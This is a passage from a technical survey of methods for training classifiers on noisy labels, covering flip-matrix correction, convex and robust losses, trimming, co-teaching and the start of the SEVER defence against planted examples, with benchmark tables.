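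A wrong matrix leads to wrong probabilities. If the analyst assumes that 10% of spam is misfiled when the true figure is 30%, obvious spam gets a spam probability of 0.78. If the analyst assumes 50%, a kind of message that is truly spam 40% of the time gets 0.56, and the filter starts to block it. No single matrix describes input-dependent noise. The matrix that is right for mail in general raises the newsletters' spam probability from 0.60 to more than 0.85.

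Patrini and colleagues estimate the matrix from the noisy data alone. They train a network with ordinary cross-entropy, then find, for each class i, the input to which the network gives the highest probability of label i. The network's probabilities for that input become row i of the matrix. This assumes that every class has some examples that certainly belong to it and that the network reproduces the recorded label frequencies accurately. In most experiments they used a high percentile instead of the maximum.

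They tested both corrections with artificial label flips between similar classes, such as cat and dog. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The image results come from single runs.

| Dataset and flip rate in the affected classes | Cross-entropy | Backward, true matrix | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 89.0 | 84.4 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
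| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

At a flip rate of 60%, most labels in the affected classes are wrong, so the third condition for symmetric losses fails. Forward correction with the true matrix still works because the matrix provides outside information about which label is correct.

The estimated matrix fails on CIFAR-100 at the same flip rate. Patrini and colleagues suggest that the dataset has too few images per class for good estimates, but the flips themselves also make the method fail. In this test, 60% of the images in each class carry the next class's label, so the images most likely to carry label i belong to the class before i. The method therefore treats the flipped labels as correct when it estimates the matrix.

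Forward correction helped much less with real label errors. On Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing images with such errors, it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, even though the matrix came from images with checked labels. One likely reason is that real errors depend on the image as well as the class, as Wei and colleagues found for CIFAR-10.

*L_DMI* (2019) proposes a loss that does not need a matrix of label-flip probabilities. The paper claims that this is the first loss proven robust to label noise of any pattern and amount, as long as the noise does not depend on the input.

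### Convex losses and four data points

For two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a linear classifier compute the score w·x, where w is a list of weights. The margin m = y(w·x) is positive when the classification is right. Cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is convex, so a linear model has no local minima that aren't global. Absolute error is an S-shaped function of the margin, so it isn't convex and can have such minima.

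Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed that random label flips can make convex losses fail. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones. The theorem covers every loss φ(m) that is convex, smooth and never increasing, has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero for large margins. The proof uses four examples, all labelled positive: one at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), for a small γ. The weights (1, 0) classify all of them correctly. For every such loss and every flip rate between 0 and one half, there is a γ for which the weights that minimise the expected noisy loss misclassify both copies of (γ, −γ), so the classifier is no more accurate than random guessing on the clean data.

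With cross-entropy, γ = 0.05 and a flip rate of 10%, the best weights are about (2.92, 3.54):

| Example | Copies | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with the best weights under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.92 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 2 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1 | 0.05 | 1.03 |

The first weight alone would have to be about 44 to give the other examples their ideal scores. But a weight that size would make the loss on the flipped copies of (1, 0) very large, so the fitted value stays near 3. The second weight rises instead, which increases the score of (0.05, 0.25) but pushes the scores of the two copies of (0.05, −0.05) below zero.

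The theorem's dataset depends on the loss and the flip rate, which are fixed first. With cross-entropy and a flip rate of 1%, the failure requires γ below about 0.0085, so it does not occur on a dataset with γ = 0.05. Long and Servedio proved similar results for boosting with early stopping and for boosting with a limit on the total size of the weights.

*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) tested four boosting methods on a version of this problem with 21 features and 1,600 training examples. With 10% of labels flipped, the two methods with convex losses misclassified 23% and 22% of clean test examples. The two with non-convex losses, which give little weight to examples that fit badly, misclassified at most 1%. On data with a wider margin, all four had error rates of 2% or less, so the failure depends on the data as well as the loss.

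### The unhinged loss

Van Rooyen and colleagues responded with a convex loss that the theorem does not cover. Their unhinged loss, φ(m) = 1 − m, is linear and becomes negative for margins above 1. It is symmetric because φ(m) + φ(−m) = 2 for every m. They also proved that, up to scaling and shifting, it is the only convex loss for which label flips never change the ranking of any two classifiers.

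The loss has no minimum unless something limits the size of the weights. With such a limit, the best weights point in the direction of the average of yx over the data. Random flips multiply this average by 1 − 2η, which changes its length but not its direction. On the four examples above, the average is proportional to (1 + 3γ, 3γ), and weights in this direction classify all four correctly for every γ. Any smooth loss is nearly linear close to zero, so using an ordinary convex loss and keeping the weights very small has much the same effect.

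Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied that the unhinged loss can fail even without noise. Their second dataset puts a quarter of the data at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), again with all labels positive. The weights (1, 0) classify every point correctly. With γ = 0.05, using the average point (0.288, 0.200) as the weights gives (0.05, −0.1) a score of −0.006, so half of the data is misclassified. The same happens for every γ below 0.0901. The loss still counts as robust because adding noise does not make the result worse.

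Van Rooyen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that squared error on the margin, (1 − m)², is also robust to random flips with linear classifiers. On Long and Servedio's original four examples with γ = 0.05, however, the weights that minimize it are about (1.13, 2.10), which misclassify both copies of (0.05, −0.05) even on clean data.

These datasets are built to cause failure, and Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data. But in tests by Patrini and colleagues, a network trained with this loss reached 50.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without added noise, compared with 68.5% for cross-entropy.

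### The linear model as the cause

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the failure to the linear model. With 10% of labels flipped, each of the four examples still has a 90% probability of a positive label. A classifier that outputs 0.9 everywhere minimises cross-entropy and makes no mistakes. This requires a score of about 2.2 at all three locations, which no choice of the model's two weights can produce.

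Adding a constant to the score would fix the problem in this dataset. Long and Servedio's argument still holds with a constant if the dataset also includes the mirror image of each example with a negative label, because the best constant is then zero. More flexible models solve both versions. Mansour and colleagues give a boosting algorithm that keeps the convex loss. It fails in the same way when it builds linear classifiers, but when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, it learns the best possible predictor for these data at any flip rate below one half.

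This narrows Long and Servedio's result without contradicting it. They had noted in 2010 that it relies on linear classifiers, because a model free to choose any score can give every error the same loss by being equally unsure on every input. Mansour and colleagues also assume that training covers every possible input, so they do not address how well the flexible model generalises. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a richer model class needs more data, and in a finite sample a very flexible model can memorise the flipped labels.

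### What noise tolerance means

In this literature, a loss is noise-tolerant if the classifier that minimises it on noisy data misclassifies the same share of clean examples as the classifier that minimises it on clean data. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that a loss that is zero for every prediction meets this definition. The unhinged loss also meets it when both classifiers are wrong half of the time.

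The definition also covers only classifications, whereas Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, ask whether flips change the estimated probabilities. Flips at rate η turn a true probability q into (1 − η)q + η(1 − q), which is on the same side of one half but closer to it. Every convex proper loss has this new probability as its only minimiser, so its estimate changes for every q except one half. Some non-convex losses have the same property, so using a non-convex loss does not by itself keep the estimates unchanged.

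A loss can have a good minimiser that training fails to find. Under absolute error, the gradient with respect to the recorded label's score has size 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that label. This is close to zero when the model gives a correct label a very low probability, so training can stall on the examples from which the model has most to learn.

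## Bounded losses in deep networks

### Memorising random labels

A deep network can usually reproduce its training labels exactly, including the wrong ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks on the result. One network matched 100% of the random labels but classified only 9.8% of new images correctly, about the same as guessing. On about a million ImageNet images, a larger network matched 95.2% of the random labels. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels and required no change in settings.

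In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) concluded that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions. They trained a network from 100 random starts, each for one epoch (one pass through the data). With real data, the network got some images right after almost every start and others wrong after almost every start. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty.

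If only some training labels are wrong, accuracy on clean test images tends to rise and then fall during training. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) reports this pattern for cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. The average probability the network assigned to the wrong labels stayed low early in training, then grew quickly as the network began to overfit.

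Memorising labels does not always ruin what a network has learned. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that networks trained on altered copies of randomly labelled images fitted those labels only in their last layers, while the earlier layers learned useful features. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had memorised the same random labels still differed substantially in how they classified new images.

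### What a robust loss can add

With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, any strictly proper loss (one minimised only by the true probabilities) recovers the probabilities of the recorded labels, errors included. If uniform noise at rate η affects K classes, a class with true probability q has the noisy probability

η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) q

When a fraction η of labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, the probability of observing a class's label rises with its true probability q as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, so the most probable class stays the same. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, an unmistakable picture of a ship gets the label "ship" with probability 0.6 and each other label with probability 0.044. Cross-entropy then trains a network that is underconfident but still classifies the picture correctly. A robust loss can't improve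 accuracy in this setting.

A robust loss doesn't help at the opposite extreme either, when the network can memorise a finite training set. Cross-entropy, absolute error and the density power loss all reach their minimum when the network gives every recorded label a probability of 1. Zhang and Sabuncu make a similar point about forward correction, which adjusts the predictions for known flip rates. If each label is more likely to be recorded for examples of its own class than for examples of any other class, a network that memorises the recorded labels also minimises the corrected loss.

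The gain must come from cases between these extremes. A model of limited capacity cannot fit each error separately, so it matters how strongly the errors affect parameters that other examples share. In a larger network, a robust loss can delay memorisation of the errors until the network has learned more from the correct labels.

Limiting a network's capacity or adding a penalty can also delay memorisation. Zhang and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, although several other networks still fitted them. Arpit and colleagues found that well-tuned dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made noise harder to fit without harming generalisation on real data. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, cite a finding that training only a small set of added parameters makes a language model more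 resistant to wrong labels but also hinders learning from correct ones.

### Why absolute error trains slowly

Absolute error tolerates uniform noise in theory, but it can be very hard to train with. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on the clean labels of CIFAR-100, and its test accuracy never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 epochs with absolute error, but reached 39.9% after seven epochs with cross-entropy.

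An untrained network gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, and at that probability absolute error has almost no gradient. The optimiser in this experiment, Adam, rescales its steps, so the slow progress depends more on the gradients' relative sizes than on their being small. Under absolute error, an example whose label already has a probability of 0.5 produces a gradient 25 times as large as one at 0.01, whereas under cross-entropy its gradient is half as large. Training with absolute error therefore concentrates on examples that the network has already begun to learn.

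### Generalised cross-entropy

As a compromise, Zhang and Sabuncu looked for a loss between the two. Cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of p by −1/p, and half the absolute error, 1 − p, multiplies it by −1. A factor of −p^(q−1), with q between 0 and 1, lies between them. Integrating this factor, with the constant chosen so that the loss is zero at p = 1, gives generalised cross-entropy:

ℓ(p) = (1 − p^q)/q

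As q approaches zero, this loss becomes −log p, and at q = 1 it is half the absolute error. Each example's gradient is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight of p^q. With q = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used in most experiments, the weight is about 0.04 at p = 0.01 and 0.93 at p = 0.9. The table shows the resulting gradient with respect to the recorded label's score.

| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Half the absolute error |
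|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.09 |

At p = 0.01, the gradient of generalised cross-entropy is about four times that of half the absolute error, which helps training to start. When obvious spam has a predicted spam probability of 0.99, one wrong label cancels the effect of about four correct ones, compared with 99 under cross-entropy.

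The loss is not symmetric, but its sum over all labels varies little. With ten classes and q = 0.7, the sum lies between 11.4 and 12.9. Zhang and Sabuncu use this range to bound the harm from uniform noise. At a noise rate of 40%, minimising the average loss on noisy labels gives an average loss on clean labels at most 0.11 above the best possible. For comparison, the largest possible loss on one example is 1.43.

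They tested the loss on artificially corrupted labels with ResNet-34, a standard image network, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives percentage accuracy on a clean test set. For class-dependent noise, the noise rate applies to the classes whose labels they flipped.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Generalised cross-entropy | Forward correction, true matrix |
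|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 81.9 | 67.0 | 87.1 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 48.2 | 9.0 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 80.1 | 45.5 | 76.7 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 42.7 | 8.2 | 47.2 | 70.8 |

Under uniform noise, generalised cross-entropy did better than forward correction, even though forward correction used the true flip probabilities. This fits the view that the gain comes from how training proceeds rather than from a better minimiser. Under class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy did worse than plain cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that flips between similar classes, such as cat and dog, led the network to give wrong labels high probabilities. p^q is then close to 1, so the loss hardly down-weights those labels.

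### The missing correction term

Generalised cross-entropy uses the same weights as the density power divergence but omits the correction that makes that divergence a proper loss. If a kind of message carries label k with frequency π_k, a flexible model that minimises generalised cross-entropy gives that label a probability proportional to π_k^(1/(1−q)). With q = 0.7 the exponent is 10/3, so label frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 become probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.21, whereas the density power loss would keep them unchanged.

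Whether this sharpening helps depends on why the labels disagree. For the unmistakable ship under 40% uniform noise, it turns a frequency of 0.6 into a probability of 0.998, close to the clean value of 1. But if careful readers would call a message spam 60% of the time, sharpening gives a spam probability of 0.79, which is too high.

The correction also changes which examples a method down-weights. With two classes, the density power loss gives an example the following weight relative to cross-entropy, apart from a constant:

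p^β (1 − p) + (1 − p)^β p

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the weight unchanged, so it depends on how confident the model is, not on whether the recorded label agrees with the model's prediction. Under the density power loss, one wrong label on obvious spam therefore still cancels 99 correct ones.

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, tested a family of losses that contains both methods. Apart from constants, the loss for recorded label y is

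Σₖ p_k^(1+β) − ((1 + β)/B) p_y^B, with B = β − λ(1 − β)

Setting λ = 0 gives the density power loss. Setting β = 0 and λ = −q makes the first sum equal to 1 and leaves generalised cross-entropy. Other settings allow strong down-weighting with only a weak form of the first term. For example, β = 0.05 and λ = −0.8 give B = 0.81.

Jana and Ghosh trained small networks for 250 epochs with 10% to 50% uniform label noise and measured accuracy on clean images. The next table gives results for 40% noise, with accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 labels for comparison. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes.

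| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 96.6 | 74.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Density power, β = 0.7 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 96.3 | 86.0 | 46.8 | 55.9 |
| rSDNet, β = 0.05, λ = −0.8 | 96.2 | 84.7 | 52.7 | 66.2 |

At the same power of 0.7, dropping the correction raised accuracy under noise by 9 to 31 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, the density power loss did little better than cross-entropy, which reached 65.5%. For classification with a flexible network, a proper loss seems to be a disadvantage under heavy uniform noise because it preserves the probabilities of the noisy labels, and the network then memorises those labels.

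Generalised cross-entropy lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the rSDNet setting in the table avoided most of that drop. The comparison may favour rSDNet, because Jana and Ghosh tried about thirty parameter settings of their own loss but only one to four of each competitor. Random variation was also large. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 and rSDNet with β = 0 and λ = −0.7 are the same loss up to scale, yet with 10% noise on CIFAR-10 they reached 55.3% and 45.2% accuracy. Absolute error did no better than guessing even with clean labels, but Ghosh and colleagues had reached 78.1% with it on another network, so results also depend heavily on the training set-up.

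Jana and Ghosh prove that their method recovers the true class probabilities, but their proof applies the divergence to the whole distribution of labels, while training applies it to one recorded label at a time. The two objectives generally have different minimisers when λ is not zero. At the setting in the table, a flexible model trained on labels that are "spam" 60% of the time would give a spam probability of about 0.82.

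### The bi-tempered logistic loss

Ehsan Amid and colleagues introduced the bi-tempered logistic loss in 2019. It replaces both the logarithm in cross-entropy and the exponential that turns scores into probabilities with adjustable versions:

log_t(x) = (x^(1−t) − 1)/(1 − t)

exp_t(x) = (1 + (1 − t)x)^(1/(1−t))

Both functions become the ordinary logarithm and exponential as the temperature t approaches 1. A negative bracket in exp_t counts as zero. The loss uses a temperature t₁ below 1 for the logarithm and t₂ above 1 for the exponential.

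The temperature t₁ bounds the loss, because log_t no longer falls to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. This limits the influence of a wrong label far from the boundary between classes. The loss also includes a correction that keeps it proper. With the ordinary exponential and t₁ = 1 − β, the loss is the density power loss up to constants. Jana and Ghosh's results at λ = 0 therefore suggest that lowering t₁ alone would do little to stop a flexible network from memorising uniform noise.

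The temperature t₂ makes probabilities fall more slowly as scores drop. If there are two classes and the recorded label's score is 10 below the other's, the usual conversion gives the label a probability of 0.00005, whereas t₂ = 2 gives it 0.09. Reaching a probability of 0.99 takes a lead of 4.6 with the usual conversion and about 99 with t₂ = 2. Amid and colleagues intended this heavier tail for wrong labels near the boundary. A small change in score barely changes such a label's probability, so the network gains little by bending the boundary around it.

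### Normalised and active–passive losses

Xingjun Ma and colleagues showed in 2020 that almost any loss becomes symmetric after one division:

ℓ_norm(y) = ℓ(y) / Σₖ ℓ(k)

Summed over all labels, the normalised loss is always 1, so the symmetric-loss theorem applies to it. However, the network can now reduce the loss either by raising the probability of the recorded label or by lowering some of the other probabilities, which increases the denominator. When the network assigns equal probability to ten classes, normalised cross-entropy is 0.1. It falls to 0.026 when the recorded label has a probability of 0.5 and the others share the rest equally, so raising that probability further can reduce the loss only slightly.

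Hu and Ma (2026) found in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* that normalised cross-entropy on its own reached only 29.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, compared with 71.4% for ordinary cross-entropy. Xingjun Ma and colleagues addressed this weakness by adding another symmetric loss. They call a loss active if it explicitly raises only the recorded label's probability, and passive if it also explicitly lowers the probability of other labels. An active–passive loss is a weighted sum of one of each, and it is symmetric because both parts are.

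One common combination adds reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the label and the prediction in the cross-entropy formula and replaces log 0 with a fixed negative number. For a single recorded label, this is a multiple of absolute error. In Hu and Ma's tests, the combined loss reached 68.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, more than twice that of its active part alone.

### Losses built from functions of one variable

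Hu and Ma construct multiclass losses from simple functions of one number, in two ways. Their first construction, target separation, takes a decreasing function h of a class's probability and subtracts a multiple of its values for the other classes:

h(p_y) − a · (sum of h(p_k) over the other classes k)

With a = 1/(K − 1), the terms cancel when this loss is summed over all K possible labels, so the loss is symmetric for any h. Other values of a can make the loss asymmetric, which in this literature means that its expected value is lowest when the model gives the most common label a probability of 1. An asymmetric loss also tolerates noise as long as the correct label is the most common one for each input.

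The other construction, binary reduction, compares the recorded label with every other class separately. It applies a two-class loss to the share p_y/(p_y + p_k) and averages over all k. Hu and Ma suppose that a network memorising one wrong label also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes. If the recorded label has a probability of 0.02, raising another class from 0 to 0.02 cuts the share from 1 to 0.5, so the loss strongly penalises such an increase.

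They combine both constructions in two losses, BEF and BQF. BEF uses an exponential function for the derivative of the base function, and BQF uses a quadratic one. The table compares them with earlier losses, including the 2025 joint asymmetric loss, an active–passive loss with an asymmetric passive part. All figures are Hu and Ma's averages over three runs. "Human errors" refers to the labels that Wei and colleagues collected, which for CIFAR-10 are those from their stress test.

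| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Active–passive | Joint asymmetric | BQF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 38.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 73.6 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% input-dependent | 37.2 | 52.7 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10, human errors (40%) | 61.8 | 75.3 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 81.8 |
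| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 40.0 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-100, human errors (40%) | 49.7 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 59.3 | 59.8 |

The newer losses clearly improve on those of 2018 and 2020, but BQF leads the joint asymmetric loss by at most 1.4 points in these tests. The lead was larger with 40% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, where BQF reached 60.3% and the joint asymmetric loss reached 56.7%.

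The type of error matters at least as much as the choice of loss. With about 40% wrong labels on CIFAR-100, BQF gains 25 points over cross-entropy when the errors are uniform but only 10 when they come from people. The gain is smaller still on Clothing1M, whose label errors are also real. Cross-entropy reached 68.0% there, generalised cross-entropy 69.1% and BEF 70.0%. On 50 classes of WebVision, a set of images collected from the web, the three losses reached 65.5%, 69.9% and 72.2% respectively.

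### Late overfitting

A robust loss can delay memorisation without preventing it. In Hu and Ma's training runs on CIFAR-100, test accuracy rose quickly with generalised cross-entropy and one of the asymmetric losses, then levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise.

The weights help to explain this. Once the network fits the correct labels well, those labels contribute almost no gradient. With q = 0.7, a wrong label with a predicted probability of 0.01 contributes a gradient four times as large as a correct one at 0.99, and a wrong label at 0.001 contributes one eight times as large as a correct one at 0.999. If the network has enough capacity to treat the mislabelled image separately, the wrong label's probability starts to rise, and its weight rises too. The weight is 0.04 at a probability of 0.01, 0.2 at 0.1 and 0.6 at 0.5, so the down-weighting fades as the network memorises the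 error.

Results can therefore depend on when training stops. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise and no data augmentation, and measured accuracy after the last of 100 epochs. Generalised cross-entropy reached 64.8%, only slightly better than cross-entropy at 62.4%. Absolute error, which had done badly with the larger network, reached 74.3%. A truncated version of generalised cross-entropy, which drops examples when the network gives their recorded label a probability below 0.5, reached 79.1%.

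### Tuning without clean labels

Using a robust loss requires choosing its parameters and a stopping point, often without any labels known to be correct. Zhang and Sabuncu held out 10% of the training data, wrong labels included, and chose the epoch with the highest accuracy on it. This is sound in principle for uniform noise. Counting mistakes is a symmetric loss, because any predicted class disagrees with all but one of the possible labels, so the noisy labels rank classifiers correctly on average. But with ten classes and 40% wrong labels, a one-point difference in clean accuracy shrinks to 0.56 points, while the standard error of a single accuracy measured on 5,000 images is about 0.7 points.

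Noisy validation is less reliable for other kinds of error. If 40% of cat pictures are labelled "dog", correcting a prediction from "dog" to "cat" adds only 0.2 to the expected number of validation images scored as correct, while correcting a prediction in an unaffected class adds 1. Tuning will then favour settings that do well on the unaffected classes. On the misreported newsletters, a filter that blocks them all even scores better than one that lets them through.

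The choice of parameters can greatly affect accuracy. Jana and Ghosh recommend β between 0 and 0.1 and λ between −1 and −0.5, and suggest choosing a pair by cross-validation. On Fashion-MNIST with 50% noise, settings within that range gave accuracies from 62% to 84%. The best setting also changed with the noise rate. On CIFAR-10, β = 0.05 and λ = −1 gave one of the lowest accuracies at 10% noise (36.9%) and the highest at 40% noise (53.9%).

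Hu and Ma used largely the same parameters for all kinds of noise in their main comparison and then tuned them for individual tasks. Tuning raised BEF's accuracy from 80.7% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, a gain three times BEF's lead over the joint asymmetric loss. The gains were largest for class-dependent and input-dependent noise, for which noisy validation labels are unreliable for choosing parameters.

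## Removing suspect examples and guarantees against an adversary

Most of the losses described so far give a suspect example a small weight. Trimming gives it a weight of zero and every other example a weight of one. This prevents the bad examples it removes from affecting the fit, but it also discards the information in any good examples it removes.

### Least trimmed loss

Let α be the share of examples to keep. The least trimmed estimator chooses the parameters θ and the set S of kept examples together, by minimising

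Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) over the αn examples i in S

With squared error, this is least trimmed squares. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) cites earlier proofs that least trimmed squares has a breakdown point of one half in linear regression with large samples. Finding the best set of examples to keep is hard, though, even for linear models. There are about 10¹³⁹ ways to keep 900 emails out of 1,000.

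Shen and Sanghavi therefore alternate between the two choices:

1. Fit the model to all the examples.
2. Compute each example's loss under the current model.
3. Keep the αn examples with the lowest losses.
4. Refit the model to those examples and return to step 2.

If step 4 finds the best fit, no step can raise the trimmed loss, so the procedure converges, but not always to the lowest loss. With the six measurements from before (five near 10 and a mistyped 50) and α = 5/6, the first pass removes the 50 because it is farthest from the mean of 16.67. The mean of the rest is 10.0.

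The procedure fails on the order data, where five correct orders of one item each put the price near 10 and one bad order records 100 items for a total of 50. Least squares estimates the price at 0.505. The bad order then has a residual of −0.5, while the good ones have residuals above 9, so the procedure drops the good order with the total of 10.2. The refitted price is 0.504, and the next round keeps the same five orders, whose squared residuals sum to about 357. The exact least trimmed squares estimate drops the bad order instead, which gives a price of 10.0 and reduces the sum of squared residuals to 0.1.

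Shen and Sanghavi prove that the alternating procedure works for linear regression under four conditions:

- Only the outputs are wrong, not the inputs.
- The clean share is above some constant, which they leave unspecified, and α is below the clean share.
- The number of examples is at least of order d log d, for d parameters.
- Every large enough subset of the inputs determines all the parameters about equally well.

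Each round then at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to a remainder proportional to the ordinary noise. When the wrong outputs are arbitrary, the theorem needs no special starting point. The order data violate the last condition because the squared inputs sum to 10,005, and the order for 100 items accounts for 10,000 of that.

The remainder does not vanish as the data grow, because a bad output that lies about as far from the true line as ordinary noise does will pass the filter. In simulations with large noise, the error of the estimate stopped falling as the sample grew. Shen and Sanghavi extend the analysis to models that pass the linear score through a known curve, but the curve's slope must stay above a positive constant. The curve that turns a spam score into a probability flattens at both ends, so the extension doesn't cover an ordinary spam filter unless its scores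 are bounded.

The starting point matters when the wrong outputs also follow a linear rule. The theorem for this case requires α to be smaller than the fraction of the data in the group one wants to fit. It also requires the starting point to be closer to that group's rule than to any other, by a margin that depends on α and the noise. If 60% of the data follow one rule and 40% follow another, with the same inputs, the least-squares fit is 40% of the way from the first rule to the second. It is therefore closer to the larger group's rule, whether or not that rule is correct.

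### Small-loss selection in deep networks

Trimming high-loss examples works for a deep network only while the network has not yet memorised the wrong labels, because examples with memorised wrong labels also have low losses. Shen and Sanghavi therefore used early stopping in the first four rounds on CIFAR-10 and restarted the network from random parameters in each round.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10. "Systematic" means that all the errors within a class carry the same wrong label.

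| Label errors | Share wrong | Training on everything | Iterative trimming | Training on the clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 10% | 86.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Systematic | 40% | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |
| Random | 50% | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| Random | 70% | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |

These runs set α five percentage points below the true clean share, which an analyst rarely knows. A worse guess can make accuracy lower than it would be without trimming. On a small subset of MNIST with 70% random errors, accuracy was 80.9% without trimming and 84.5% with α five points below the clean share, but 68.0% with α fifteen points below it.

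A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes, because training on a wrong label makes similar wrong labels look more plausible in the next round. To reduce this risk, *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks with different random starts. In each small batch of data, each network picks the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network takes its gradient step on them. Both networks use nearly all the examples at first, and the share they drop rises steadily over the first ten epochs until it equals the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assume is known.

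The co-teaching paper's hardest test moves 45% of each class's labels to the next class, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 55 to 45. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 49.5% accuracy, a single network selecting its own examples reached 58.1%, and co-teaching reached 72.6%. On CIFAR-100, the three methods reached 32.0%, 31.6% and 34.8%, so selection barely helped. With 20% uniform noise, forward correction with an estimated flip matrix beat co-teaching by 84.6% to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and by 61.9% to 54.2% on CIFAR-100.

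Dropping exactly the noisy share turned out not to be best. On MNIST with 45% of labels moved to the next class, accuracy depended on the share dropped as follows:

| Share of each batch dropped | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 22.5% | 66.7% |
| 45% (the true noise rate) | 87.6% |
| 56% | 97.9% |
| 67.5% | 69.5% |

Ranking examples by loss is imperfect, so dropping a larger fraction than the noise rate removes more of the mislabeled ones, but dropping too many leaves too little data to train on. Han and colleagues prove nothing about the method and leave its theory to future work.

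### Why the size of each example is not enough

Both methods evaluate each example separately. In a model with many parameters, an adversary can therefore plant examples that look ordinary individually but together change the fit a lot.

Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and the gradients of clean examples at the correct parameters average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Each clean gradient then has a length close to √10,000 = 100, almost always between 97 and 103. The adversary adds examples whose gradients also have length 100 but point in the same direction. A filter that removes unusually long gradients does not remove them. If these examples make up 1% of the data, they shift the average gradient by 0.01 × 100 = 1 in that direction, as much as the standard deviation of a single clean example. In general, the shift is ε√d, where ε is the contamination rate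 and d is the number of parameters, so such filters protect a model only when ε is small compared with 1/√d.

Loss is no better as a criterion, because training fits the model to the planted examples, which then often have lower losses than the genuine data.

The planted examples stand out in one direction, where their gradients have a component of 100 and clean gradients mostly have components between −3 and 3. They raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100, so an analyst who doesn't know the direction can find it by looking for the one in which the gradients vary most.

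This also limits the harm that remains once no direction has a suspiciously large variance. If a share ε of the examples lies a distance Δ from the rest along some direction, it shifts the average by εΔ and contributes ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance. When the variance is at most V in every direction, the shift is therefore at most

√(V · ε/(1 − ε))

At ε = 1% this is about a tenth of √V, whether the model has ten parameters or ten thousand.

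### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, turn this observation into a procedure that wraps around an ordinary training method:

1. Train the model on the examples that remain.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most. (This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one gradient per row.)
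4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the scores are small enough overall, stop and return the model.
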